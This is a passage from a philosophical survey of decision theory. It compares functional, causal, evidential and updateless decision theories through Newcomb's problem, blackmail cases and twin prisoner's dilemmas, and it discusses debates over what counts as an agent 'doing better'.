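Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT has the same problem. If the world is deterministic, an agent can perform only one act, so a CDT agent who considers the alternatives is also imagining impossibilities. She imagines her act changing while her decision function stays the same, which is like imagining that a working calculator displays the wrong sum. Schwarz denies that causal theorists imagine this. When they consider what would happen if an agent took one box, they suppose that her decision function returns "one box" and that the predictor made a mistake. This is coherent if the predictor is fallible, so Yudkowsky and Soares's reply has force only when the predictor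 is perfect or the other player is an exact copy.

Schwarz suggests replacing the impossible supposition with an ordinary one, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Such agents are possible, so no logical truth has to change. This works well when a predictor has studied the agent, because he would have seen the difference if the agent had been of another kind. It works less well when two strangers happen to reason alike, since one could have been different without the other changing. FDT is supposed to let such strangers cooperate, so it would lose some of its distinctive advice under Schwarz's proposal.

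### Which function is a physical process computing?

Even with a good theory of counterpossibles, an FDT agent needs to know which other things compute her function. The philosopher William MacAskill objects that there may be no fact about this. His example is a foreign calculator that works like ours but displays a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours displays one. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means the same abroad as it does here, but the same function if it means the opposite there. The physical process is the same on either interpretation. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor computes the agent's function also depends on how we interpret the predictor's workings, and that FDT then gives no definite advice.

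Bensinger's explanation of the name "functional" answers part of this. An FDT agent considers which outputs another agent produces for which inputs, not the steps in between, so she needn't decide whether two different programs use the same algorithm. But this doesn't settle the question MacAskill's calculator example raises about what counts as the same output.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's behavior seems to determine how to interpret the outputs of her model. Some states of the model lead her to fill the box and others lead her to leave it empty, so those states are the outputs that matter to the agent, whatever symbols represent them. A privileged interpretation is harder to find when two agents have no connection with each other.

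A defender of FDT could also reply that it doesn't need a fact about computation. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what computations are, and they describe the scenarios an agent imagines as tools, like notes on scratch paper. The agent could then use whichever model best predicts the other agents. But a model can predict well while including correlations that FDT tells her to ignore, as in the termite letter and the smoking case, so she still needs a way to tell which correlations to keep.

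Similar agents raise the same problem in a more practical form. Suppose voting costs $1,000, and each of ten people will receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT agents will vote, because each recognises that the others will reason as she does. Real voters only partly resemble one another. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Nick Beckstead asked how he could estimate, even in principle, how many extra votes his own decision would bring his preferred presidential candidate. Demski replied that he would ask how strongly other voters' decisions correlate with his, and how strongly they would correlate if he forgot some of what he knows. This answer, which he called "the EDT answer", gives degrees of similarity a clear meaning, but it relies on correlations, which FDT was supposed to improve on. Soares and Levinstein agree that FDT needs a theory of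 similarity between algorithms and that nobody has yet produced one.

### FDT as a success-first theory

Bensinger places this work in the success-first tradition because MIRI's researchers criticise CDT for its results. They object that agents who follow CDT make choices they know they will regret, would do better by following another rule, and can lose any amount of money to someone who exploits them.

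Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the same way. They give three reasons for taking only one box in the transparent Newcomb problem: agents would commit to it in advance if they could, agents who do it never have to pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what the boxes contain, and agents who do it get richer. They think the first two reasons have force because of the third. If restricting one's own options or avoiding information produced more utility, they would recommend that instead.

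Bensinger also thinks the FDT paper poorly explains its relation to the philosophical literature. It lists Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* and Meacham's article among its forerunners but does not mention Greene, whose dissertation appeared four years earlier. Schwarz, who refereed a version of the paper for a journal, complained that it left out *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's similar "Disposition-Based Decision Theory".

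The omission affects how readers understand the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a third account of expected utility, alongside those of EDT and CDT, so causal theorists naturally ask for evidence that its strange conditionals are true. Greene would first ask which theory's followers do best, and would treat FDT's formula as a description of what those followers do.

FDT also goes further than Greene, who by 2018 no longer counted predictions made before an agent's birth. For Soares and Levinstein, the timing makes no difference, because the predictor was computing the same function that the agent would later compute. An FDT agent would take one box in such a case and would probably find a million dollars in it, although nothing about her caused anyone to put it there.

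## What counts as doing better

Greene disagrees with Soares and Levinstein about whether to count money that a predictor set aside before an agent was born. They agree about who gets the money, so adding up the winnings won't settle the disagreement. To say that one theory's followers do better than another's, we have to decide when to start counting, which problems to include, what else changes when an agent's theory changes, and which probabilities to use when averaging. The comparison is neutral only if we can make these choices without assuming that one of the theories is correct.

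### Before or after the agent looks

Suppose 2,000 people face the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Half of them always take only the large box, and the other half always take both boxes. The predictor fills the large box for people she expects to take only that box, and she is right about 99% of each group.

| | Large box is full | Large box is empty | Average for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
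| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers end up $979,000 richer on average. But among people who saw a full box, two-boxers end up $1,000 richer, and the same is true among people who saw an empty one. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because nearly all the one-boxers saw a full box and nearly all the two-boxers saw an empty one.

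If the predictor responds only to what people would do on seeing the large box full, an FDT agent does as well as a two-boxer when that box is empty but gets $1,000 less when it is full.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz uses this point to question whether FDT agents do better. His main example is blackmail. Suppose exposure would cost the victim $100,000, and the blackmailer demands $10,000 from 99% of the people who would pay and 1% of the people who would refuse. On average, people who would pay lose $9,900 and people who would refuse lose $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing. But among people who have received the demand, those who pay lose $10,000 and those who refuse lose $100,000.

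Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count how likely an agent is to face blackmail in the first place, as an engineer would when building an agent to do well over its whole life. But he thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well agents who follow it do across a wide range of problems, however those problems came about. On that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. He admits that he can't prove his test is better.

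In Schwarz's version, the blackmailer asks for only $1, and he considers it insane to refuse. A reader objected that FDT recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. With the figures above, FDT would recommend paying $1, because people who would pay lose 99 cents on average and people who would refuse lose $1,000. It recommends refusing only if the blackmailer approaches fewer than about one in 100,000 of the people who would refuse. Schwarz replied that a blackmailer could be that reliable without being perfect, which is all his example needs. If the blackmailer were perfect, no FDT agent who would refuse would ever receive the demand, so the comparison after the demand would include no one who refuses.

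Demski objects to comparisons that start with agents already in the situation. He thinks nobody should state a decision problem without a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction". He thinks we should then judge agents by how well they deal with the whole construction, which in the blackmail case includes the blackmailer's decision about whom to approach. Sometimes a construction can't put the followers of a certain theory into the situation, as with the perfect blackmailer. Demski thinks this can be a point in the theory's favor, because its followers have made a bad situation impossible.

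While defending FDT's advice in a case called Bomb, Demski acknowledged that FDT uses a different notion of a decision problem from its rivals. If an agent is certain what each of her options will get her, CDT and EDT need no other information. An FDT agent also needs to know how likely she was to end up with those options.

His requirement is reasonable, since we can't calculate an average without knowing how many people of each kind face the problem. But Schwarz could accept a full account of how the agent came to face the problem and still hold that it is irrelevant to what she should do now. In Greene's case of the two psychologists, the better plan also depends on where the construction starts, so theorists who all describe constructions can still disagree about the starting point.

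Another reader tried to defend FDT without asking the agent to ignore what she sees. The reader argued that someone who seems to face blackmail may be only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's thinking. If she refuses, she probably is hypothetical, and so is her ruin. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. The reader's suggestion is easier to accept if the blackmailer runs a simulation so detailed that it has experiences like the victim's, but the story doesn't require one.

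### Which problems are fair

Anyone can make a decision theory look bad by inventing a person who punishes agents for following it. Schwarz imagines someone who gives CDT agents excellent options and FDT agents only bad ones. An engineer who expected their agent to meet this person would be wise not to build an FDT agent. Most people would call the example unfair, but they need a rule that excludes it without also excluding Newcomb's problem.

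One possible test of whether a dilemma is fair is Greene's condition that rewards must not refer to the theory the agent uses. In the manuscript that Schwarz refereed, Yudkowsky and Soares instead considered a dilemma fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does, or would do, in that dilemma. They claimed that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair dilemma.

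Both rules exclude the person who punishes FDT agents, but they differ about other predictors:

| What the predictor does | Greene's rule | Yudkowsky and Soares's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gives worse options to anyone who follows FDT | Excludes it | Excludes it |
| Gives worse options to anyone who would leave the $1,000 in the transparent problem | Allows it | Excludes it |
| Fills a box for every player if a simulated FDT agent takes only that box | Seems to allow it | Excludes it |

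Suppose the predictor in the middle row offers one-boxers a choice between $1 and $2, and offers everyone else a choice between $100 and $200. Every theory recommends taking the larger amount, so FDT agents get $2 and CDT agents get $200. The predictor responds to an act, regardless of which theory leads to it, so the case satisfies Greene's rule as he words it. It breaks Yudkowsky and Soares's rule because the outcome depends on what the agent would do in another problem. Greene can accept the result because he doubts that any theory does best in every appropriate experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares can't, since they claim that FDT never does worse.

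The predictor in the last row simulates an FDT agent facing Newcomb's problem, no matter who is actually choosing, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. An FDT agent knows that the simulation will choose as she does, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. CDT and EDT agents know that the simulated agent follows a different theory from theirs and expect it to take one box, so they take both and get $1,001,000.

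In this case every player has the same money in front of her, and the FDT agent ends up $1,000 poorer. She can't explain this as two-boxers explained their losses in Newcomb's problem, by saying that they never had the chance to get a million dollars. Her defenders can reply that the players face different problems, because only an FDT agent's choice is linked to what is in the box. This may be a good reply, but it assumes that two people can face different problems even if the same money is in front of them, which causal theorists deny.

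Schwarz makes a related objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's rule by asking what it means for an outcome to "depend" on the agent's behavior. If it means that her behavior is evidence of the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means that her behavior causes the outcome, a causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem itself is unfair, because her winnings also depend on a box whose contents she can't influence. Schwarz thinks there may be a reading on which FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he considers it tailored to FDT.

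We also have to decide whether the agents in a fair comparison must want the same things. Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent that cares about others than a selfish FDT agent. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each twin gets 1 year in prison if both stay silent and 5 years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. Suppose each CDT twin cares equally about both sentences. If her twin stays silent, the total is 2 years if she stays silent too and 10 if she confesses. If her twin confesses, the total is 10 years either way. So CDT recommends silence, and each serves 1 year, as two selfish FDT agents would. Similarly, a vengeful CDT agent would refuse to pay blackmail.

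One reader replied that if we change what agents want, we lose the distinction between goals and strategies, and with it any standard for comparing decision theories. This is right if we are asking which theory best serves a given set of goals. But Schwarz was answering a different argument, that evolution should have favored creatures who refuse blackmail and cooperate with their twins. Evolution can change creatures' desires as well as how they decide, so the success of such creatures doesn't show that they follow FDT.

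### Son-of-CDT and the choice of dependence

The answer to Schwarz's question about what "depends" means affects the score even when everyone agrees on the problem and the goals. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) gives an example called Evidential Blackmail. A trading program assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher asks it for $100 million under the same conditions as in the termite letter, with the scandal in place of the termites.

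Among programs that receive the request, those that pay lose $100 million and those that refuse lose $150 million. An EDT agent can therefore say that programs that pay, as it does, end up richer than those that refuse. If we instead compare policies from before the request, paying loses an average of 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million, and refusing loses an average of 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that EDT gives bad advice, but an evidential theorist who compares only agents with the same evidence can reject the policy comparison that makes EDT look bad.

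CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. They differ on what an agent should become if it can rewrite itself. Son-of-CDT is the procedure that a CDT agent would then adopt, based on what rewriting itself would cause. Son-of-CDT takes one box if a predictor studies the agent after the rewrite, because he will find the new procedure and predict accordingly. It takes both boxes if he studied the agent beforehand, because the rewrite won't change his prediction.

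We can see the drawback of this in a twin prisoner's dilemma with Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs. Each twin gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose someone copies a CDT agent on Monday, each twin can rewrite itself on Tuesday, and they play on Wednesday. Let p be the probability that the other twin will cooperate.

- Adopt a procedure that cooperates: p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p
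- Adopt a procedure that defects: p × 3 + (1 − p) × 1 = 2p + 1

Neither twin can change p by what it does on Tuesday, because the other is already a separate agent. Each therefore adopts a procedure that defects and gets 1, whereas two FDT agents would cooperate and get 2 each. If the agent had rewritten itself before it was copied, its twin would have inherited the new procedure. Cooperating would then have been worth 2 and defecting 1, so son-of-CDT would have cooperated.

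Bensinger finds it arbitrary that the date of adoption should matter so much. He imagines someone who adopts son-of-CDT at 20 and later has to decide whether to vote with a group of similar people. In his view, she would take into account similarity that came from a summer they spent together after she turned 20, but not from a childhood together. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who debated the subject with him online, doubts that she would consider even the later similarity, since changing how she decides doesn't cause the others to vote.

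Retro Blackmail, another case from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, builds on a simpler one. In the simpler case, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost him and a trading program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million. He is cautious, so he will release the virus only if he is confident that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, so he releases the virus.

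Before the researcher studies it, a CDT agent would choose to become one that refuses to pay. But in Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original source code when the agent can first rewrite itself. He uses the code to predict both how the agent will rewrite itself and whether its successor will pay. Let d be the probability that he releases the virus. A successor that pays will lose an average of d × $100 million, and one that refuses will lose an average of d × $150 million. Rewriting has no causal effect on d, so the agent adopts a successor that pays, and the researcher releases the virus. He would predict that an FDT agent would refuse, and so would not release the virus.

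Bensinger concludes that son-of-CDT gets less utility than FDT. Garfinkel replies that this depends on how we measure utility. By definition, son-of-CDT is the procedure whose adoption would cause the greatest increase in expected utility, so if we measure causally, no other procedure can be better for the agent to adopt. FDT does better only if we also count things that adopting a procedure doesn't cause, such as what the twin does. A causal theorist has no reason to count those things, so an argument that starts by counting them is circular.

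Both measurements use the same payoffs. Changing both twins from defecting to cooperating raises each one's payoff from 1 to 2, while changing only one lowers her payoff from 1 to 0. Soares and Fallenstein accept both calculations. They say a programmer who can alter one of the agents after the copying should make it defect, but someone who writes a program to play against its own copy should make it cooperate. So the disagreement is about which programmer an agent resembles when it decides for itself. A causal theorist thinks it resembles the one who can alter only one agent, while a supporter of FDT thinks it resembles the one who writes the program for both, because both agents compute the same function.

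The difference matters even if the twin is an imperfect copy. Soares and Fallenstein also consider an opponent who does the same as the agent 90% of the time. Cooperators average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defectors average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. But if one agent switches to defecting while her opponent's behavior stays the same, she still gains 1.

Bensinger tries to avoid the circularity by measuring success as "actual average utility" instead of expected utility, since the theories calculate expected utility differently. Garfinkel finds this puzzling, because even FDT evaluates a choice by its expected results. Someone who accepts terrible gambles and gets lucky has high actual utility, but she hasn't chosen more rationally than someone who accepts good gambles and loses.

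Comparing average payoffs answers part of this objection, because averaging over enough cases removes the effect of luck. If people pay $10 for a 1% chance of $100, an occasional winner gains $90, but a large group will lose about $9 per person on average. But averaging doesn't tell us which cases to average. The average payoff is 2 for FDT agents who play against FDT copies, 1 for son-of-CDT agents who play against copies made before adoption, and 0 for a lone cooperator whose twin still defects. Theorists agree that these are all actual payoffs but disagree about which to compare.

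Greene's approach gives Bensinger only limited support. Greene's causal experiments start when the agent can first adopt a theory. If she can do so only after the copying, the experiment favors son-of-CDT. If she has followed a theory all her life, the copying happens after the experiment starts, and the experiment favors cooperating. So two people who both put success first can still disagree about FDT.

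Schwarz describes a case in which counting functional dependence seems to make FDT's followers worse off. In Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children. CDT recommends not having them, because he already exists and nothing he does now could change that. Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

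One reader objected that a CDT agent can choose a happy life, while an FDT agent who decides against children would never have been born. A supporter of FDT could add that we should count the people who would never have existed if FDT had given different advice. But if we surveyed actual people, we would find only miserable FDT agents and happy CDT agents. Greene could exclude the case because the father made his choice before the son had a decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares can't exclude it for that reason if they also want to count predictions made before an agent's birth.

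### Which starting probabilities to use

Anyone who compares policies from before an observation also needs probabilities from before it. In counterfactual mugging, if h is the agent's starting probability of heads, a policy of paying is worth:

h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100

This is positive if h is more than about 1%, and few people would disagree about h when the coin is fair. But suppose the predictor uses whether an ancient legend is true instead of a coin toss. Someone who started with a probability of 50% should adopt a policy of paying, and someone who started with 0.5% should not, because its expected value for her would be −$49.50. We have no series of similar legends that could show which of them started with the right probability.

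Greene's method doesn't give us a way to choose between the two agents either. It makes the chances in each agent's experiment match her own probabilities, so each has the more successful policy there. This is sensible if we only want to test how people use their probabilities, but then we can't use success in these experiments to decide which probabilities to start with.

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) make a broader argument of this kind in *Winning isn't enough*. As AI safety researchers, they often hear that people should choose between decision theories, or between ways of forming beliefs, by picking the ones that "win". They think that winning offers very little guidance on any precise interpretation. For decision theories, they cite Caspar Oesterheld's earlier argument that there is no objective measure of performance. A commenter who had discussed the essay with them summarised the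 problem as circularity, since anyone who defines winning precisely has already settled on a decision theory.

Winning can mean avoiding choices that are certain to leave you worse off than some alternative. Many arguments for Bayesian probability show that people who violate its rules will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But these arguments show only that a person should act as if she had some set of probabilities and utilities, and the two people who disagree about the legend can both do that. Clifton and DiGiovanni add that someone can avoid sure losses without consciously using a single set of probabilities. She might think that the chance of rain is somewhere between 20% and 60%, and rule out a plan only if some alternative is better throughout that range. An even bet on rain is good at 60% and bad at 20%, so she may accept or decline it.

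Winning could also mean doing well in the long run. Some methods try several strategies, keep the ones that have worked best, and eventually do almost as well as the best strategy available. But these methods need many attempts and clear feedback, so they can't answer questions like one that Clifton and DiGiovanni raise, whether a change to an advanced AI system will lead to a catastrophe.

A person might instead trust whatever has worked in the past, but she then needs a reason to expect the same causes to be at work in the new case. Going with her gut may work well for judging people, for example, but badly for picking stocks. If she defends her view of the causes by saying that her way of forming such views has worked before, she needs a further reason to trust that record. Clifton and DiGiovanni think that she must eventually appeal to a principle that she accepts for some reason other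 than its results, such as Occam's razor, which gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. They note that the razor's past success can't establish that it will keep working, because the evidence fits equally well with the hypothesis that it will stop working tomorrow.

Some people call a theory a winner because it recommends what they already thought was right. For example, someone may be sure that refusing to pay is the winning choice in Evidential Blackmail, and count this in favor of CDT. She may have good reason to trust that intuition, but it is a judgment about the case, not a measurement of how well anyone did.

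Several commenters doubted that anyone holds the view Clifton and DiGiovanni attack. One said he knew of nobody who thinks avoiding sure losses is enough to tell us what to do. Clifton and DiGiovanni replied that arguments from sure loss are common, and gave examples of people who reject a view because they dislike what it recommends. Perhaps few people would defend the view in this simple form, but Bensinger and Yudkowsky do treat getting more utility as a reason to prefer one decision theory to another. It therefore matters whether they can say what getting more utility means without relying on the theory they prefer.

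A more technical objection is that a person who uses a range of probabilities, and works out her permissible plans afresh at each step, can make a series of choices that is certain to be worse than another she could have made. DiGiovanni agreed that she must also rule out plans that were already bad in this way from an earlier point of view. This solves the problem, but she then has to consult her earlier probabilities, much as an updateless agent does. The commenter also argued that if she bets as though she had one particular set of probabilities, those probabilities should at least fall within her range. DiGiovanni replied that they may only be a convenient way to describe her behavior and needn't be reasonable for her to believe.

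The same commenter suggested that a range of probabilities may give more guidance about plans than about single acts. Suppose someone has no idea whether donating to a certain cause does more good than harm. She may still think it better to read a report and recommend donating only if the report is favorable than to read it and recommend nothing. DiGiovanni accepted this, but said it doesn't settle whether she should read the report or do something else with her time, because research has side effects that are hard to evaluate. Someone later imagined a report that takes five seconds to look up and has no side effects on balance, and claimed that this leads to a contradiction. He withdrew the claim when DiGiovanni pointed out that giving advice based on the report can be better than staying silent, even if one can't say whether advice given without reading it would be.

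Others think the standard of success is clear and only the way to meet it is uncertain. On one version of this view, the best decision theory is the one that gets the most expected utility over the whole history of the universe, and we lack only an account of what would change if an agent chose differently. This standard would settle when to start counting in counterfactual mugging, since the history of the universe includes the time before the coin toss. But calculating expected utility requires probabilities, and comparing two theories requires saying what else would be different if an agent followed one instead of the other. The missing account is therefore part of the standard, and CDT, EDT and FDT differ on it.

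## Whether success is a criterion of rightness or a test of procedures

Suppose everyone agreed on how to measure success, and that the followers of one decision theory do best. It might follow that the theory is right about which acts are rational, or only that it is a good theory to follow. Moral philosophers mark this difference by distinguishing criteria of rightness from decision procedures.

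A criterion of rightness is a claim about what makes an act right or, in decision theory, what makes it rational. A decision procedure is a process an agent follows to make decisions. William MacAskill illustrates the difference with chess in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The winner is whoever checkmates the other player's king, but a player who keeps only that in mind will probably lose. She does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early.

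### The distinction in utilitarianism

According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if it contributes at least as much to good states of affairs as any alternative would. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, defended the theory against critics who thought that nobody could put it into practice. The article's Polish translation, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), sets out three of their arguments:

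- Someone who stops to compare the consequences of saving a drowning man with those of not saving him has in effect chosen not to save him.
- An agent who has to choose between A and B must first calculate which is better. But calculating is itself an act, C, so she must first compare A, B and C. That comparison is a further act, D, and so on without end.
- Richard Brandt imagined a Frenchman in wartime England, where the government has asked people to heat their rooms to no more than 50°F. He reasons that nearly everyone will comply, so he can heat his room to 70°F without harming the war effort. Critics ask what would happen if everyone reasoned like this.

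Bales thought that all three arguments mistake act utilitarianism, which is an account of what makes acts right, for a set of instructions for making decisions. Utilitarians had already answered that people can follow rules of thumb, such as keeping their promises. The critics replied that an agent must still decide whether to follow the rule in each case, which starts the regress again. But if the theory is only a criterion of rightness, it applies to whatever she does, whether or not she has calculated. Bales did not claim that the theory is true, and he defended only the version on which an act's rightness depends on its actual consequences.

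His distinction answers the first two arguments better than the third. A critic can accept that act utilitarianism is not a set of instructions and still deny that the Frenchman acts rightly when he turns up the heat.

Peter Railton used a similar distinction in *Alienation, consequentialism, and the demands of morality* (1984). In reply to the objection that someone who always tries to produce the best results will become alienated from her friends, he argued that consequentialist theories need not be self-defeating in this way. *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation* (Cocking and Oakley 1995) describes his proposal as one in which a person's commitment to the consequentialist criterion governs her friendships without being her motive in them. She might visit a sick friend out of affection, but change how she lives if her friendships did more harm than good.

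Cocking and Oakley object that whether a relationship is a friendship depends partly on the conditions that govern it, and that the conditions governing a consequentialist's relationships are still consequentialist. Even so, philosophers widely recognise the position, which Eggleston (2014) calls indirect utilitarianism in *Act utilitarianism*.

### Garfinkel's notation

Garfinkel applied the distinction to decision theory in his debate with Bensinger. He writes R for a criterion of rightness and P for a decision procedure:

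- R_CDT is the claim that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value.
- P_CDT is a procedure that takes only those actions that R_CDT counts as rational.

Garfinkel thinks philosophers who discuss "CDT" usually mean R_CDT, while AI safety researchers usually mean P_CDT. He thinks that if CDT is a criterion, saying an agent "uses" it is as odd as saying she uses deontology, the view that some acts are right or wrong regardless of their results.

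Someone who accepts R_CDT need not recommend P_CDT. Suppose an agent learns on Thursday that a predictor who is right 99% of the time will study her on Friday and offer her Newcomb's two boxes on Monday. She can choose on Thursday which procedure to follow from then on.

1. If she adopts P_CDT, the predictor will probably leave the opaque box empty. The expected value of adopting it is $11,000.
2. If she adopts a procedure that takes one box, the predictor will probably fill the box. The expected value of adopting it is $990,000.
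3. Adopting a procedure is an act with effects like any other, so R_CDT implies that she should adopt the one-boxing procedure on Thursday.
4. By Monday, nothing she does can change what is in the box. R_CDT implies that taking both boxes is rational and that taking one is not.

The third and fourth steps don't contradict each other, because the third evaluates what she does on Thursday and the fourth evaluates what she does on Monday. A supporter of R_CDT can say that it was rational for her to become someone who would later act irrationally. Garfinkel adds that most proposed criteria sometimes imply that it is rational to build agents who behave irrationally. Critics treat this feature, called self-effacement, as evidence against R_CDT, but that is a separate argument.

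Newcomb's problem differs somewhat from Bales's cases. The person who calculates while a man drowns is bad at performing right acts, but wouldn't be if they could calculate instantly. The agent in Newcomb's problem would do worse with P_CDT even if it instantly and correctly identified every act that R_CDT counts as rational. She is more like Railton's affectionate friend, who may sometimes do less good than she could but is still better off with her affections.

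### Three ways to put success first

Garfinkel also describes a criterion, R_UDT, that he tentatively associates with the success-first approach. According to R_UDT, an action is rational only if it would have been chosen by whatever procedure would have produced the most expected value if the agent had consistently followed it over her lifetime. But someone can put success first without accepting any criterion of this kind.

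| What success is for | Claim | Is it rational to take both boxes once the predictor has filled them? |
|---|---|---|
| A criterion for acts | An act is rational only if the most successful procedure would choose it | No |
| A standard for procedures | A procedure is better if agents who follow it do better | No answer |
| A design specification | Someone who wants to build a successful agent should give it the procedure that will make it successful | No answer |

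The criterion for acts contradicts CDT as philosophers understand it. Taking both boxes is the only rational choice according to R_CDT but is not rational according to R_UDT. Greene's formula, that the rational act is the one recommended by a theory that does best in the problem at hand, has the same consequence.

But Greene's formula considers one problem at a time, while R_UDT considers a lifetime. They can differ if an agent's approach to one problem affects what she is offered in another. The predictor described earlier offers only $1 or $2 to people who would leave the $1,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and $100 or $200 to everyone else. Being a one-boxer costs an agent $198 each time she meets this predictor, and gains her an average of $979,000 each time she faces the transparent problem. If she met this predictor more than about 4,944 times for every transparent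 problem, the best lifetime procedure would take both transparent boxes. R_UDT would then imply that taking one box is irrational, but Greene's formula would still favor taking one.

A supporter of FDT can also claim that an act is rational if it has the highest expected value according to FDT's formula, and treat the success of FDT's followers as evidence for this criterion rather than part of it. On Greene's view, by contrast, an act is rational because a successful theory recommends it. The two views give different results in cases where the prediction was made before the agent was born.

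There is a similar choice in ethics. Rule consequentialists respond to cases like Brandt's by judging acts according to rules that have good consequences. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* instead proposes judging acts by their consequences but changing the decision theory used to select them. This is meant to capture the force of the question "What if everybody did that?" without the arbitrariness of detailed rule-consequentialist theories.

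A standard for procedures need not contradict R_CDT. Adams (1976) notes in *Motive Utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham judged motives good or bad only by their effects. Someone can think a motive is good without thinking that every act it leads to is right. Similarly, a causal theorist can think it is better to be a one-boxer, much as it might be better to be tall, and still think that taking one box is irrational.

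A conflict arises if the standard also tells agents which procedure to adopt, because adopting a procedure is an act. For the twins who could rewrite themselves only after the copying, R_CDT recommends adopting a procedure that defects. A supporter of FDT who advises each twin to adopt a procedure that cooperates contradicts R_CDT, even if she says nothing about what either should do in the game.

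A design specification is advice to whoever builds the agent. R_CDT implies that a builder should choose the design with the best effects, so a causal theorist can accept the specification if it measures success by the effects of building the agent. Garfinkel points out that the right procedure to build into an agent may not be the right one for that agent to adopt. For example, the twins' builder should make them cooperate, even if that is not the right procedure for the twins themselves to adopt.

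### MacAskill's complaint

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend FDT because it achieves more utility than its rivals. MacAskill collects passages from their paper and finds that they mean several things by this. In different passages they discuss how well FDT's followers do, the average result of facing one dilemma repeatedly, results in practice, results in "fair" dilemmas, and how well an agent would do in possible worlds other than her own.

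MacAskill thinks that when FDT's proponents call it more successful, they most often mean that an agent who runs FDT will get the most utility over its lifetime. If so, they are looking for the best procedure and judging each act by whether it conforms to that procedure. CDT and EDT are criteria that evaluate acts directly. MacAskill therefore complains that FDT is "not playing the same game", and finds it odd that a whole paper compares the three theories as if they were rivals.

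He also doubts that FDT would be the most successful procedure. In a world where people burned FDT's followers at the stake, almost any other procedure would do better. No human brain could carry out the calculations that CDT, EDT or FDT requires at every moment, so the best procedure for a person is a collection of rough rules.

Greene's conditions for a fair test would exclude both points, because he assumes unlimited computing power and ignores rewards that depend on which theory an agent follows. These conditions make sense for finding out what is rational for an ideal agent, but less sense for choosing a procedure for people to use, since people have limited time and may face prejudice against their way of thinking.

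Yudkowsky and Soares try to connect the best procedure with the correct criterion. They argue that supporters of all three theories would consider it great news that a daughter they love follows FDT, and that it would then be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one her parents had to hide from her for her own good.

MacAskill answers that the best news depends on the circumstances. If the daughter might have the cancer gene from the smoking case, he would hope that she follows EDT. This is a good reply to an argument about news, since her following EDT could be a sign that she lacks the gene. But teaching her EDT would not remove the gene, and would only deprive her of the pleasure of smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares would do better to ask which theory her parents should teach her. Even then, a causal theorist could teach her daughter to take one box and still believe that taking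 both is rational. To rule this out, Yudkowsky and Soares need the premise that the correct criterion is always a good one to follow.

MacAskill prefers a view he calls Global CDT, on which we evaluate acts, characters, rules and everything else by their expected effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. This is so if, for example, other people can tell what sort of person someone is, or if past cooperators get more chances to cooperate. He thinks Global CDT preserves what is attractive about FDT, but it does not preserve cooperation between the twins who are already separate when they choose their procedures.

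I think MacAskill's complaint applies to the argument for FDT more than to FDT itself. He introduces the theory by giving it a formula of the same kind as the formulas for CDT and EDT. In the notation used above for those theories, it would be:

FDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S † A) × U(A and S)

Here P(S † A) is the probability that S would be the case if the agent's algorithm were to output A. MacAskill notes that, strictly speaking, FDT evaluates the outputs of algorithms and not acts, but he doesn't expect this to matter for his purposes. If FDT is read as evaluating acts, it ranks the same set of options as CDT and EDT do and can be a rival criterion of rightness, but the argument that its followers do best is still about procedures.

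Demski replied that the vagueness was partly deliberate, because "FDT" was meant to cover a family of theories. He thinks the claim about utility is clearer for UDT, where it means that UDT gets the highest expected value according to the agent's starting probabilities.

MacAskill had already objected to this standard with an example. Someone initially thinks that she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and discovers that she prefers hummus. Her starting probabilities favor avocado, but she should obviously choose hummus. Demski answered that UDT evaluates policies, which can assign different acts to different discoveries. Suppose she was initially 70% confident that she would prefer avocado, and a sandwich is worth 1 if she prefers it and 0 if she doesn't. A policy of always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.7, while a policy of choosing whichever she turns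 out to prefer has an expected value of 1. UDT therefore recommends hummus once she discovers that she prefers it.

This answers the example and shows that UDT can serve as a criterion for acts. It doesn't explain why belonging to the best policy would make an act rational, which a causal theorist denies in Newcomb's problem.

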